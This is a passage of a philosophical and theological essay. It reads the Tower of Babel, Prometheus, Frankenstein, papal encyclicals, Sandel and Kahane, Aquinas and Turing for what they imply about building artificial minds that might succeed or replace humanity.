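Josephus emphasises the builders' rebellion, but he also supplies the main rival reading, that their offence was to settle in one place when God had told human beings to fill the earth. God gives that command in Genesis 1 and repeats it to Noah's family after the Flood. *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) attributes the same reading to the medieval commentator Nachmanides. The OUPblog essay also supports it, treating the city as more important than the tower.

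This reading fits the wording of the story better than the pride reading. The builders say they want to avoid being scattered, God scatters them, and what they stop building is the city. The Hebrew verb for scattering also occurs in Genesis 10, where the Canaanite families spread out and nobody blames them. The essay concludes that "God's judgment" is too strong a term, because God was enabling people to do what he had made them for. The reading's weakness is that nobody in Genesis 11 mentions the command.

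This reading is awkward for opponents of succession. The essay pictures the builders as a small group hiding from a large new world, and Sutton could describe people who want humanity to stay in charge in much the same way. The best reply is that God gave the command to fill the earth to human beings. People who sent out machines to fill it and then died out would not have obeyed, just as the builders would not have obeyed by sending out statues. This is an objection to machines replacing humans, but not to the two coexisting. It also depends on the command still being unfulfilled, and a successionist could argue that eight billion people have already filled the earth.

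### One language as an instrument of empire

Other scholars read the story as an attack on imperial rule. Melvin's *On the Tower of Babel* cites Christoph Uehlinger's 1990 book *Weltreich und "eine Rede"* ("World Empire and 'One Speech'") as a leading example. On this view, the single language stands for an empire's suppression of local languages and cultures, and God's judgement falls on powers such as Babylon that oppressed Israel and Judah. Uehlinger compared the phrase "one speech" with Assyrian kings' boasts that they had made conquered peoples speak with one mouth. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, whom Polonetsky and Tene cite, likewise called Babel the Bible's first critique of empire, and held that God wanted many nations from the start.

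The city's name supports this reading better than the plot does. The story contains no king and no conquered people. The whole earth has one language before anyone lays a brick, and the builders talk to "one another" as partners. To give the city a tyrant, Josephus and Augustine had to bring in Nimrod from the previous chapter. Sefaria's *Bereishit Rabba 38:7 onwards*, part of an ancient commentary on Genesis, records a disagreement among the rabbis about whether unity was the trouble. Rabbi Nehemiah thought that having one language led the builders to rebel, but Rabbi Judah thought that their unity counted in their favour and that God would have accepted them if they had repented.

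If the story condemns imposed uniformity, it applies directly to how companies are now developing AI. Polonetsky and Tene estimate that two governments, half a dozen companies and a handful of individuals hold most of the computing power, capital and talent that will shape the technology. The story would condemn a successor made by one of them and imposed on everybody, but not many different successors made by many peoples for their own purposes.

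The same reasoning is also a problem for anyone who wants a worldwide ban. Polonetsky and Tene are wary of any single global framework for AI, and suggest that differences between national rules may be the last safeguard against one company or country deciding the human future. They cite ancient Israel's high court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict, presuming that judges who all agreed had stopped thinking. But differing national rules give little protection against a machine that could replace everyone, because one country that permits it decides for all the others. A critic who relies on the imperial reading has to accept that some prohibitions need to be universal.

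### A story without a punishment

In a 2007 article in the *Journal of Biblical Literature*, the Old Testament scholar Theodore Hiebert rejected the traditional reading of Babel as a story of pride and punishment. He found that interpreters had repeated this reading with little variation from *Jubilees* onwards, and that Milton, Bruegel and the makers of children's Bibles had established it in popular culture. The Christian Century quotes his conclusion that there is "no support in the story for viewing God's actions as punishment". Hiebert argues that the narrator meant to explain where the world's languages and cultures came from, and that their diversity is God's design.

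The story contains no word of blame, and the builders suffer no harm beyond dispersal, which counts in Hiebert's favour. But OUPblog's essay notes that in the early chapters of Genesis human beings repeatedly cause a problem and God responds to it, and the tower story may fit that pattern. God's remark in verse 6 also reads more naturally as concern than as approval, and he gives the builders the very outcome they were trying to prevent, which may suggest that the narrator disapproves of them. Middleton (2022), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, describes Hiebert's article as a challenge to practically all previous readings and records that André LaCocque criticised him in the same journal. Strong (2008) also published a response there, *Shattering the image of God*.

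If Hiebert is right, nobody can cite Babel as a condemnation of building anything. Critics could still argue that if God wanted many human cultures, ending all of them at once would undo what he did at Babel. A successionist might answer that machines could have cultures too, and Moravec in effect did, since he expected culture to outlive our DNA. Critics would then have to show that God wanted human cultures in particular.

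### Idols, bricks and a fallen worker

Other rabbinic answers focus on idolatry. The school of Rabbi Ishmael held that the "name" the builders wanted to make was an idol. In the Talmud, Rabbi Yirmeya bar Elazar divided the builders into three factions, of which one wanted to live at the top of the tower, one to worship idols there and one to wage war. *A Jewish Reading of Magnifica Humanitas* (Skorka, 2026) takes the Talmud to conclude that the builders were making an idol. It also cites Rabbi Obadiah Sforno, who wrote in Italy around 1500 that the tower would have become a kind of deity for all humanity. Whoever ruled the city would then have ruled everyone, because everyone would have had to travel there to worship. Sforno's view explains how idolatry and political power could be one offence.

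*Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a retelling of biblical stories, adds an account of how the builders worked. Editors probably completed it in the eighth or ninth century, according to Sefaria's *Pirkei DeRabbi Eliezer*. The plain had no stone, so the builders fired bricks and raised the tower to about seven *mil* (roughly seven kilometres). Workers carried bricks up a ramp on the east side and came down one on the west. In the version in Sefaria's *Pirkei D’Rabbi Eliezer, Horev 24*, nobody paid attention if a man fell and died, but if a brick fell, the builders sat down and wept, and asked when another would come up in its place. Abraham saw this as he passed by and cursed them, calling on God to confound their speech.

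Polonetsky and Tene say that hauling a brick to the top took a full year, which would explain the weeping. That detail is not in the passage from *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, but it clarifies the builders' reasoning, since a brick at the top had taken a great deal of labour to get there and they could find another man. Nothing in Genesis supports the episode, so it has little value as an interpretation of what the biblical author meant.

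As an ethical judgement, this reading does not need that support, and it meets the conditions for a principled objection better than any of the readings so far. It rests on the principle that people are worth more than the things they are building, which would apply in any century. It permits towers but forbids treating the workers as expendable, and it requires no belief in God. Polonetsky and Tene apply it to autonomous weapons and to firms that use AI to become more productive while treating the people who did the work as items to optimise away. A laboratory that accepted many deaths to get a successor built would be an even clearer case.

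The comparison doesn't fully fit successionists. A brick has no interests, but they think a successor may be a being whose life matters. If so, mourning its loss would not repeat the builders' mistake, and the question would become how to weigh two kinds of being that both matter. The story still condemns people who mourn the loss of a machine but ignore a human death.

### Pharaoh's tower

The Qur'an also has a tower of baked brick, but its builder is Pharaoh. He tells his chiefs that he knows of no god for them but himself. He then orders his minister Haman to fire clay and build a high tower so that he can look at the God of Moses, although he is sure that Moses is lying. The commentary *Maarif-ul-Quran* gives a practical reason for the firing, which is that half-baked bricks could not have carried the load. In another chapter, as translated in CCI Study App's *Moses Meets Pharaoh*, Pharaoh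 hopes to reach "the roads of the heavens". The translator Muhammad Asad says in his notes on al-quran.info that the verb for looking at the God of Moses could also mean ascending to him. He explains that Egyptians worshipped many gods but regarded each Pharaoh as an incarnation of the divine, so Pharaoh's claim to his chiefs does not deny that other gods exist.

Unlike Genesis, the Qur'an identifies the fault. The next verse in quran.is' *Surah Al-Qasas* describes Pharaoh and his soldiers as arrogant in the land "without right" and says they thought they would never return to God, so they did not expect to answer for what they did. Pharaoh was guilty of this before Haman fired any bricks, and the tower is his way of mocking Moses.

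A Muslim who applied this passage to successors would therefore object to makers who think nobody can hold them accountable. Unbelievers can share that objection if they replace the divine judge with courts and the public. The objection does not apply to makers who submit to both, and it has no bearing on how capable their machines may be.

### Babel against Jerusalem

Leo XIV opens his encyclical (paragraphs 7 to 10) by contrasting Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's ruined walls in the book of Nehemiah, and he returns to Babel in paragraphs 129 and 130. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, went back to Jerusalem and organised the work. Polonetsky and Tene stress that each family was responsible for its own section of the wall, whereas the builders of Babel had one tower and one name. Leo warns of a "Babel syndrome" marked by profit, uniformity and reduction to data.

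Both of Leo's examples are construction projects, so he is not using Babel to argue against building. His complaint about uniformity fits the imperial reading, and his complaint about data is close to the brick midrash. He addresses pride, but he also says a good deal about how people organise the work and what they want from it.

Jewish readers disagree about how close the encyclical's reading of Babel is to their own tradition. Skorka, an Argentine rabbi who discussed Babel with Pope Francis in 2010 and again in one of their last conversations, finds the rabbinic texts "strikingly similar" to the encyclical. He takes the moral to be that science and technology become destructive idols when people value them above other people. Polonetsky and Tene write that Babel looks different from inside Judaism, and they present the rabbis' readings as sharper than the usual warning against hubris.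 The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Of the several rabbinic readings, Skorka chooses the ones about idols and bricks, which Leo's text resembles, while Polonetsky and Tene are mostly contrasting the rabbis with the popular version of the story.

In the Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026), David Zvi Kalman thinks that Judaism's small size and lack of a central authority allow many little experiments in AI theology and policy, and he wants local religious leaders to try them. If uniformity is the danger, these experiments are a more fitting response than any single document from Rome, including Leo's.

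Leo's choice of Nehemiah is less obvious than his choice of Babel. Skorka describes Nehemiah's walls as guarding a city of Jews devoted to the worship of God alone, which makes Jerusalem an example of shared work but hardly of a plural society. In *Nehemiah* 5, though, he finds devotion to God combined with relief for the exploited poor, which is closer to Leo's purpose. The pairing puzzled the reviewer in *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a LessWrong post, and a commenter who found it clear wondered whether the difference came from Christian and Jewish habits of interpretation. Arruñada (2026), in *Babel Without Jerusalem*, accepts the choice that Leo offers but complains that Leo spends almost the whole text warning against Babel and says very little about how to rebuild Jerusalem. Readers therefore learn which motives and structures to avoid in engineering successors, but not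 whether a superior mind could ever have a place in the rebuilt city.

The table sets out how each reading bears on a project to build successors.

| What the builders did wrong | What a reader who accepts this would condemn | What that reader could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelled out of pride | Makers who seek renown or independence from God | The same machine from makers with better motives |
| Refused to fill the earth | Replacement that leaves no humans to fill it | Superior machines living beside humans |
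| Imposed one order on everyone | One company or state forcing its successor on the world | Many successors, made by different peoples |
| Nothing; the story explains cultural diversity | At most, the ending of all human cultures | Building successors |
| Made an idol | Giving a made mind the trust owed to God | Making the mind without worshipping it |
| Valued bricks above workers | Treating people as expendable for the project's sake | A project that sacrifices nobody |
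| Acted like Pharaoh, as if answerable to no one | Makers who escape all accountability | Makers who accept it |
| Showed Leo's "Babel syndrome" | Development for profit, uniformity and reduction to data | Development free of all three |

### Does anyone at Babel make a mind?

The builders in Genesis make bricks, and the table contains no objection to superiority as such. The closest thing in the tradition to a made being is the idol. In a passage of the Genesis commentary quoted in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Tower of Bavel*, the builders propose to put an idol at the summit with a sword in its hand, as if attacking God. In an Aramaic translation of Genesis, quoted in Sefaria's *The World of the Tower*, they go further and expect the idol to make war on him. Here people make a champion, arm it and place it above themselves, but neither passage describes the idol as able to think.

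The rabbis' argument against idols usually relies on that lack of thought. Later in the same chapter of the commentary, the young Abraham is minding the shop of his father Terah, an idol maker. He smashes the stock, puts the stick in the hand of the largest idol and tells his father that the idols fought over an offering of flour. Terah asks why he is making fun of him, since idols have no knowledge. Abraham tells his father to listen to his own words. This argument would not work against an artificial successor that had knowledge. The writer Yuval Levin's use of Psalm 115, as Polonetsky and Tene report it, has the same problem. The psalmist mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak, and warns that those who make them become like them. The warning can apply to an intelligence without feeling or compassion, but not if its makers manage to supply both.

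Abraham makes another argument in the same scene, and it still holds. A customer says that he is fifty, and Abraham pities a man of that age who would worship an object one day old. However clever the new thing is, its makers came first and know that they made it. This would be an objection to obeying a machine as though its word were beyond question, but not clearly to leaving the world to one, since parents can leave everything to a child without worshipping the child.

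The Talmud has a story about making a person, but it is not set at Babel. The American Enterprise Institute essay *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language* recounts that the sage Rava created a man, and that Rabbi Zeira returned the creature to dust because it could not speak. The essay concludes that artificial beings without language are worthless at best and dangerous at worst. Machines can now produce language, so this test would no longer exclude them for being silent.

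Polonetsky and Tene connect Babel to machines more capable than their makers. They recall the midrash in which a builder asks for an axe, receives a spade and splits his partner's skull. They fear that superior systems will run markets and institutions that people can no more follow than ants can follow a bond market. People who cannot understand a world, they argue, cannot govern it, correct it or meaningfully consent to it. This is a good reason to worry about coexistence. In Genesis, however, God causes the loss of understanding in response to the builders, so the story illustrates the danger but contains no rule against causing it.

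God's remark that nothing will now be impossible for the builders could be read as a general objection to growing power, and a superior mind would extend human power more than any tower. But Rabbi Abba bar Kahana took the words "and now" as God's invitation to repent, and the rest as a decree that God issued only after the builders said no. Even on the ordinary translation, God is concerned with what a united people can do. If that power were itself the offence, the verse would condemn every large collaboration in a shared language, including modern medicine.

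## What do Prometheus and Frankenstein warn against?

The Greek stories about Prometheus include the making of minds, which the Babel story does not. Prometheus, one of an older family of gods called the Titans, steals fire for human beings and suffers for it. Popes and philosophers now use "Promethean" as a reproach for people who are driven to use human skill to master the given world. The ancients told several stories about him, though the adjective suggests a single story with a single moral. In one of them, he saves humanity from being replaced.

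### Four ancient versions and a Christian one

The poet Hesiod told the story of Prometheus twice, around 700 BCE. Prometheus tricked Zeus at a feast by hiding the good meat of an ox inside its stomach, dressing the bones in fat and letting him choose. Zeus took the bones and, in his anger, kept fire from mortals. In *Theogony*, Prometheus then stole it in a hollow fennel stalk, and Zeus answered the theft with an "evil thing", a woman formed from earth. In *Works and Days*, the smith god Hephaestus made her by mixing earth with water and giving the mixture a human voice and strength, and Athena was to teach her weaving. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Myths of the Greek and Roman Gods* notes that only this second poem includes her jar and explains the name Pandora, by the gifts all the gods gave her.

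Pandora can talk and work, so she is closer to an artificial successor than the Tower of Babel is. But gods make her, not humans. Zeus orders her made out of malice, so that men will be "glad of heart while they embrace their own destruction". Prometheus has warned his brother Epimetheus never to accept a gift from Zeus, and Epimetheus accepts her anyway. Readers could learn from this to ask who made an appealing machine and what its maker wants, but not whether to make one themselves. Hesiod also treats women in general as a plague on men, which is a reason to discount his verdict on Pandora.

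Hesiod tells the Prometheus story mainly to explain why life is hard. He says that if Zeus had not hidden the means of living, a day's work would feed a person for a year. He also concludes that nobody can outwit Zeus. His version is the closest of the ancient ones to the popular moral about defying the gods, though much of the punishment falls on mortals who stole nothing.

In the tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, traditionally credited to Aeschylus although many scholars now doubt it, the moral is almost reversed. After Zeus's servants fasten him to a rock, Prometheus explains that Zeus, newly in power, planned to wipe out humanity and create a new race, and that he alone opposed the plan. He then gave mortals blind hopes so that they would stop foreseeing their doom, and he gave them fire. He also claims to have taught them building, number, writing and medicine. The chorus of sea nymphs thinks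 he did wrong, and he agrees that he did so knowingly. Yet Zeus behaves like a tyrant throughout, so the play hardly teaches that whatever a god forbids is wrong. Prometheus's name is an odd one to give people who want a better race to replace humanity, since in this play he opposes Zeus's plan to replace us.

The blind hopes are a more mixed gift. People who knew the hour of their death might never build or plant anything, so hope makes the other arts possible, but it can also keep a builder from seeing what the work will lead to.

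In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras, a paid teacher of public speaking and politics, tells a third version. The gods leave Prometheus and his brother Epimetheus to equip the newly made animals, and Epimetheus gives away all the claws, hides and speed before he gets to human beings. Prometheus steals technical skill and fire to make up for the mistake. Human beings can now feed and house themselves, but wild beasts kill them while they live apart, and whenever they gather in cities they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus fears that the whole race will perish, so he sends Hermes to bring them justice and a sense of shame. Hermes asks whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many patients. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share, because cities cannot exist if only a few have them.

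In Protagoras's version of the myth, the danger is skill without justice, and Zeus gives people justice without taking the skill away. He uses the story to explain why the Athenians consult experts about shipbuilding but let any citizen speak about policy. By the same reasoning, people who make artificial minds would need to give them justice as well as intelligence, and the makers' technical skill would give them no special authority to decide whether those minds should inherit the world. The argument does not depend on any knowledge being reserved for the gods, and it would still hold in a society that had made such minds for centuries.

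Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, from the first years of the common era, presents Prometheus as a maker. The world already contains fish, birds and beasts but lacks an animal with a higher mind that can rule them. Ovid says that either the creator of the world made human beings from divine seed, or Prometheus mixed fresh earth with water and shaped it in the image of the gods. The passage mentions no theft or punishment. Ovid admires the new being as more capable than everything before it, and he does not consider the older animals' view of their new ruler.

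Christians could therefore use the name Prometheus as praise. Tertullian, who thought dyeing cloth was a sin, told pagan readers in his *Apology* (about 197) that God, who formed man from the ground, is the true Prometheus. A believer can still hold that only God may make such creatures. But on this view, making a thinking creature out of lifeless material cannot be wrong in itself, because God did it and called it good.

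Ted Peters, a Lutheran who rejects the charge of playing God, quotes the transhumanist Simon Young in Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022). Young wrote in 2006 that "from Prometheus to Frankenstein" the myth always comes from resignation to human limits and a "cowardly fear of the unknown". He may be right about Hesiod's version of the Prometheus myth, but he is wrong about Plato's, in which nobody suffers for having technology and a god intervenes to keep its users alive.

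### A creature made and left

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, and Victor Frankenstein, like Ovid's Prometheus, is a maker of people. As a student, he assembles a body from dead parts and brings it to life. He hopes that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source", and thinks that no father could deserve his child's gratitude so completely. When the creature opens its eyes, its ugliness horrifies him and he runs away. The creature is stronger and hardier than any human but starts with the mind of a newborn. It learns to speak by spying on a family through a crack in a wall, and it reads *Paradise Lost*. When it approaches people, they beat it or flee. Later it murders Victor's young brother, closest friend and bride.

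Many readers think that Victor's wrong was to make the creature at all. Victor himself warns his listener about men who aspire to be greater than their nature allows, and Shelley wrote in her introduction to the 1831 edition that any human attempt to imitate the Creator's work would have frightful effects. On this reading, Victor would have done wrong even if he had been kind and attentive to the creature. But Victor is the main witness, and he has a motive to blame his ambition, since that sounds grander than admitting that he ran away from a helpless being because of its face. He advises against ambition as he dies, then almost at once takes this back and says that another may succeed where he failed.

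The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in his essay "Love Your Monsters" that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, and that people should look after their technologies as they look after their children. The creature says something similar when it confronts Victor, telling him that it ought to have been his Adam and that it was benevolent until misery made it a fiend. The plot mostly supports this, since the killings begin only after long neglect. Peters, in the Patheos article, pairs the "hubris of Prometheus" with the "recklessness of Frankenstein". This is closer to Latour's reading than to the view that Victor trespassed on forbidden ground, because a person can be reckless without trespassing.

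On the abandonment reading, people may make artificial successors, but the makers owe them the same continuing care that Verhey's imitators of God would owe. The novel shows what that care would involve.

- The makers would have to plan the creature's upbringing before they made it. Victor spends close to two years on the body and no time on what happens next.
- They would have to listen to its claims. The creature asks for a companion, and Victor first admits that it has a right to some happiness from him.
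- They would also owe protection to everybody whom the creature might harm. Victor keeps silent while a court hangs a servant for his brother's murder.

These duties can conflict. Victor begins to make a female creature, then tears her apart because he fears the pair would have children who might threaten humanity's existence. He also reasons that she would be a thinking being and might refuse to honour a bargain struck before she existed. Anyone who hopes to make superior successors under agreed terms faces the same problem, since the successors will not have agreed to those terms. Near death, Victor concludes that he had duties to his creature but greater ones to other people. His conclusion depends on numbers, so it would be different if creatures outnumbered people.

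Parents who raise their children and then die have not abandoned them, so makers can care for a successor and still leave it the world in the end. But switching on a powerful, inexperienced mind and leaving it to manage alone would be abandonment. A successor that began with an adult's knowledge and judgement would need less from its makers, though they would still owe it an explanation if it asked why they made it as they did. All these duties assume that the creature can be wronged. Latour extends his advice to technologies that cannot be, and for them "love" can only mean maintaining the technology and attending to how it affects people.

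The novel also gives some support to a narrower objection, that nobody should make a new kind of mind until people can give it a tolerable place in the world. A blind old man talks kindly with the creature until his sighted family comes home and his son attacks it. Victor's affection would not have changed how strangers behaved, and one maker cannot compensate for rejection by a whole society. This objection would lapse if people learned to live with such minds, and it doesn't depend on any view about what belongs to God.

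### "Promethean" in papal teaching

Popes who have used the word "Promethean" apply it to misplaced trust. In *Caritas in Veritate*, an encyclical on economic development, Pope Benedict XVI (2009) wrote that humanity goes astray if it thinks it can re-create itself through the "wonders" of technology, as economies do when they rely on the "wonders" of finance. He called this a "Promethean presumption" and argued instead that each person builds an "I" on a self that he or she has received. He does not object to technical skill itself, which he praises in the same chapter as a response to God's command to till and keep the earth. He then asks whether man is the product of his own labours or depends on God, and treats the two answers as mutually exclusive. A believer need not accept that, because someone can make a great deal of himself and think that God sustains him while he does it, as Benedict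 himself says about work.

Four years later, Pope Benedict XVI told the Vatican's council for charity that a "technological Prometheanism" had joined an older materialism (*Address of His Holiness Pope Benedict XVI*, 2013). He said people who combine them reduce the mind to the brain and treat whatever is technically possible as morally permissible. He thought this came from a wish to be free of every bond, which denies that man is a creature and a child. His examples were mostly about the human body, including what he called "gender" philosophies, and he did not mention artificial minds.

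In 2013 his successor, Pope Francis, applied the word to a religious attitude rather than to technology. *Evangelii Gaudium* criticises the "self-absorbed promethean neopelagianism" of some Catholics, who trust their own powers and feel superior because they keep the rules. Pelagius was an early fifth-century teacher whom Augustine opposed for holding, as Augustine saw it, that people can become good without grace, God's unearned help.

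Pope Francis (2015), in his environmental encyclical *Laudato Si*, criticised Christian teaching for often passing on a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world" through an inadequate account of human beings. He wrote that the dominion God gives in Genesis should mean responsible stewardship. In an argument close to Plato's story, he cited the theologian Romano Guardini to say that modern people have not learned to use power well, because conscience and responsibility have not grown along with technology. He also warned against the opposite mistake of seeing no special value in human beings. Successionists who regard humanity as a passing stage would be more open to that criticism than to the charge of mastery.

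Leo XIV brings these uses together in paragraphs 127 and 128 of the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Like the Commission, he holds that people can become "more than human" only as a gift from God. He contrasts this with "Promethean dreams", because humanity is saved by a relationship, not by "enhanced self-sufficiency". The comparison rules out one reason for building, the expectation that a machine or an improved body will do for people what grace does.

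That does not cover other reasons for building a successor. An engineer who builds a superior mind to cure diseases, or because minds are interesting, is not trying to save herself by it. A successionist like Sutton is even further from self-sufficiency, since he expects his own species to give way. Leo's statement in paragraph 126 that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" does cover such a person. He grounds it in the good that people have done through just institutions, witnesses and daily faithfulness. It is a claim about the worth of human beings, and it does not depend on whether those who would replace them are proud.

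Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, explains the charge most clearly, using "Promethean hubris" to mean overestimating what science and technology can do. He argues that technology cannot save people, because more intelligence does not cure sin and a much longer life would only prolong their estrangement from God. He does not object to invention, and thinks Christians should thank God for it. On this view, hubris is a factual mistake, which the builders could correct without stopping work.

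Peters also insists that technology, however dramatic, is only a tool whose purposes human beings must set. He cites as evidence a proposal by Nick Bostrom in which people would "try to give" an AI the goal of following other, hypothetical AIs. The example shows that somebody has to give a machine its first goal, but not that the machine remains a tool afterwards, since parents also give children their first aims. If the artificial successors people have in mind would be agents, calling them tools assumes what is in dispute.

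### Sandel's argument from the gift

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel tried to object to genetic enhancement in terms that unbelievers could accept. *Mastery Without Mystery* (Kahane, 2011) quotes the central passages. Sandel thinks the deepest objection is to "the human disposition it expresses and promotes", rather than to harm to the child or the perfection that parents seek. In his view, parents who choose their child's traits are trying to master the mystery of birth. Even if the child does well, they lose the humility and wider sympathy that come from having to love a child whose traits they did not choose. Sandel calls the willingness to accept what comes without our asking "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May.

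Sandel argues more broadly that enhancement shows a "Promethean aspiration to remake nature" to suit our desires, and that people who have this aspiration stop seeing human talents as gifts. If they succeeded, they would have "nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". Knowing that our talents are partly luck also gives us a reason to share with the unlucky, and that reason weakens if we think we made ourselves. Sandel still approves of medicine, because curing a disease lets a child's natural capacities develop and does not override them. So his objection applies to some interventions and not others, and it would apply to a society that had always designed its children.

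### Kahane's reply

Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks Sandel has misunderstood both mastery and the unbidden. He distinguishes the unbidden from the unpredictable. Sunrise is predictable, but it is unbidden because nobody controls it. He also distinguishes what is unbidden for someone from what is unbidden absolutely. A speaker's last-minute cancellation is unbidden for the organisers but not for the speaker, who chose it. An event is absolutely unbidden only if no agent brought it about.

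Kahane therefore argues that if God exists and governs everything, nothing is absolutely unbidden. He gives the example of the Moravian Church, whose members once drew lots to decide even whether a couple should marry. They believed that God's good will determined the lots, so they were not exalting chance. A believer who says "Thy will be done" accepts what happens as part of a plan, whereas being open to the absolutely unbidden means accepting that there is no plan. Sandel had presented openness as a value that believers and unbelievers could share. Kahane concludes that, if it is a value, people can realise it fully only in a world without God.

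He then asks why an unbeliever should want to leave things to chance. Without providence, leaving alone something that matters means leaving it to a process that does not aim at anything good. Unless something forbids it, we do better to choose, so unbelievers have a presumption in favour of mastery.

Sandel might say that mastery cuts people off from everything outside their own will. Kahane replies that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. People can only master what resists them, and a person who tries to bring about something good submits to a standard he did not invent. Nobody can change the past or make two and two equal five. But Kahane concedes that a spoiled child whose every wish comes true may lose sight of such limits, and that technology might do the same to adults.

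Kahane argues that parenthood doesn't strengthen Sandel's case. Parents already choose their partners and use contraception. If unpredictability were so valuable, people could marry by lottery, or governments could require contraception that fails at random, yet nobody thinks families suffer because we don't do these things. Genetic selection would still be a matter of probabilities. Parents who wanted to impose an arbitrary will on a child would pick its traits at random, as happens in nature.

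Kahane argues that opponents of enhancement are themselves trying to control the future when they try to preserve the unbidden by forbidding a technology. He says they seem to want "a very predictable and *familiar* kind of unpredictability", and may be afraid of losing control. He also asks believers, if God gives each of us our genetic endowment, and choosing someone's endowment shows a vicious attitude, "what does that say about God?"

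### What is left of the argument from mastery

Kahane is right that Sandel's language does not suit both believers and unbelievers as well as Sandel hoped. An unbeliever can use "gift" only loosely, because a gift needs a giver, and a believer cannot accept that anything is absolutely "unbidden", because that would mean it had no giver. This weakens the claim that one attitude serves both groups, but it does less damage to the attitude itself, because Sandel needs a child's traits to be unbidden only by the parents. A child whose traits her parents did not choose reminds them that they are not her authors, whether God chose those traits or nobody did.

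The question about God is weaker than it looks, because a choice can be proper for one person and presumptuous for another. A judge may imprison a thief, but a neighbour who locks the thief in a cellar for the same term commits a crime. A believer can likewise say that God may decide what a person will be and a parent may not. But this reply assumes that God has reserved that power, and it is difficult to say which powers God has reserved.

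Kahane's charge that prohibition is also mastery holds for laws, which bind people who disagree, but not for restraint in general. Someone who decides not to read her husband's diary controls herself and leaves him as free as before. A parent who declines to choose a child's traits is in the same position. Kahane's presumption in favour of choosing also assumes that the chooser knows what is good and can bring it about. That is a reasonable assumption about preventing a disease, but a much larger one about designing the minds that will outlast us.

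Artificial minds have no natural lottery for an engineer to override, so when Sandel's argument about children is applied to machines, only the worry about the maker's disposition still applies. A person who wanted to be surrounded by minds that only did as he wished would come to resemble Kahane's spoiled child, and he could get this more easily from obedient machines than from children. This is an objection to one way of living with artificial minds, and it applies most to those least like independent successors.

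Kahane's argument supports Sutton's suspicion of people who want to control the future, but founding a line of successors is also an attempt to control it. If Sutton replies that he would leave the successors free to develop as they may, he meets Sandel's demand but still faces the worry about ignorance. To satisfy both, the makers would have to know those minds well enough to trust them without having dictated what they want, roughly as parents know a grown child.

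## May creatures make minds greater than their own?

Few people think parents need special permission to have a child. An engineer who compares herself to a parent assumes that she may also bring a mind into the world, but many believers suspect that God has kept that power for himself.

### What only God can do

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose theology still shapes Catholic teaching, held that only God creates. He argues for this in Question 45 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, available on New Advent as *The mode of emanation of things from the first principle*. He uses "create" strictly, to mean making something from nothing. A craftsman needs wood or brass, which he did not cause, and nature also needs matter to make one thing out of another.

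Aquinas reasons that the more widespread an effect is, the more universal its cause must be. Existence is the most widespread effect, so only God, the universal cause, can produce existence as such. Some earlier thinkers supposed that God could lend this power to a creature and use the creature as a tool. Aquinas replies that a tool must contribute something of its own, as a saw helps to make a bench by cutting wood. Creation starts with no material for a tool to work on, so no creature can create, even as God's instrument.

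When Aquinas says that only God creates, he is describing an impossibility, though people sometimes quote the phrase as a prohibition. Nobody can trespass by using a power he doesn't have. An engineer who arranges silicon and electricity is doing what a craftsman does, however astonishing the result. Aquinas treats parents similarly. A father causes human nature to exist in his son, and he needs matter to do it. He does not cause human nature itself, or he would be the cause of himself.

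Creation in this sense is mainly about dependence on God rather than beginnings. A lecture in the Gifford Archives, which preserve a long-running Scottish lecture series on religion, explains that theologians would apply the word even to finite things that had always existed. For Aquinas, creation adds nothing to the creature except a relation of dependence on God. An artificial mind would therefore be God's creature no matter who assembled it, because it would depend on God as fully as any other creature does.

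Aquinas thought that human understanding is not the work of any bodily organ, so the soul that understands cannot arise out of matter. Parents provide a body, and God creates each rational soul directly, as the Catholic Church still teaches. If this is right, no arrangement of parts could produce a rational soul, and engineers who build a machine usurp nothing. If God does not give the machine a soul, they have made an elaborate artefact, and if he does, they are in roughly the position of parents.

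Aquinas had an explanation for how ordinary people can have brilliant children. He held that some bodies are better suited to thinking than others, and that God gives each body a soul in proportion. He also held that any excellence in an effect must already exist in its cause, but the parents need not possess the excellence themselves, because God is the cause of the soul. The same reasoning would allow an unusually well-built machine to have a better mind than its makers.

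### Turing's reply to the theologians

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, came close to this position without believing it. Turing (1950) defended the idea that machines could think and dealt with nine objections to it. The first, a theological one, was that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, and that therefore no machine can think.

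Turing said that he could accept no part of this, but he answered in theological terms anyway. He thought the objection restricted God's omnipotence. God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, and would probably do so along with a mutation that gave the elephant a better brain. He could do the same for a machine. People who built one would no more be "irreverently usurping His power of creating souls" than parents are, since both provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

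Turing tried to make the Christian view look arbitrary by asking what Christians thought of "the Moslem view that women have no souls", but Islam teaches no such thing. The Qur'an promises paradise to believing men and women alike.

The comparison with parents is much better, and it answers the charge of usurpation, but it doesn't show that building the machine is permissible. According to Catholic teaching, God gives a soul to a child conceived in a laboratory, as he does to any other child, and the couple were still wrong to conceive it there. So God's cooperation with an act doesn't prove that he approves of it. Nor does his power to give a machine a soul mean that he would. Parents can point to the command in Genesis to be fruitful and to a very long record of children having minds, but engineers have no such command or record. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the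 theological objection at length and argues that Turing's quick refutation is not a real refutation.

Turing also had a theory about why people liked the objection. They want to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and ideally *necessarily* superior, because then there is no danger of losing their "commanding position". He didn't think this wish deserved a refutation and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

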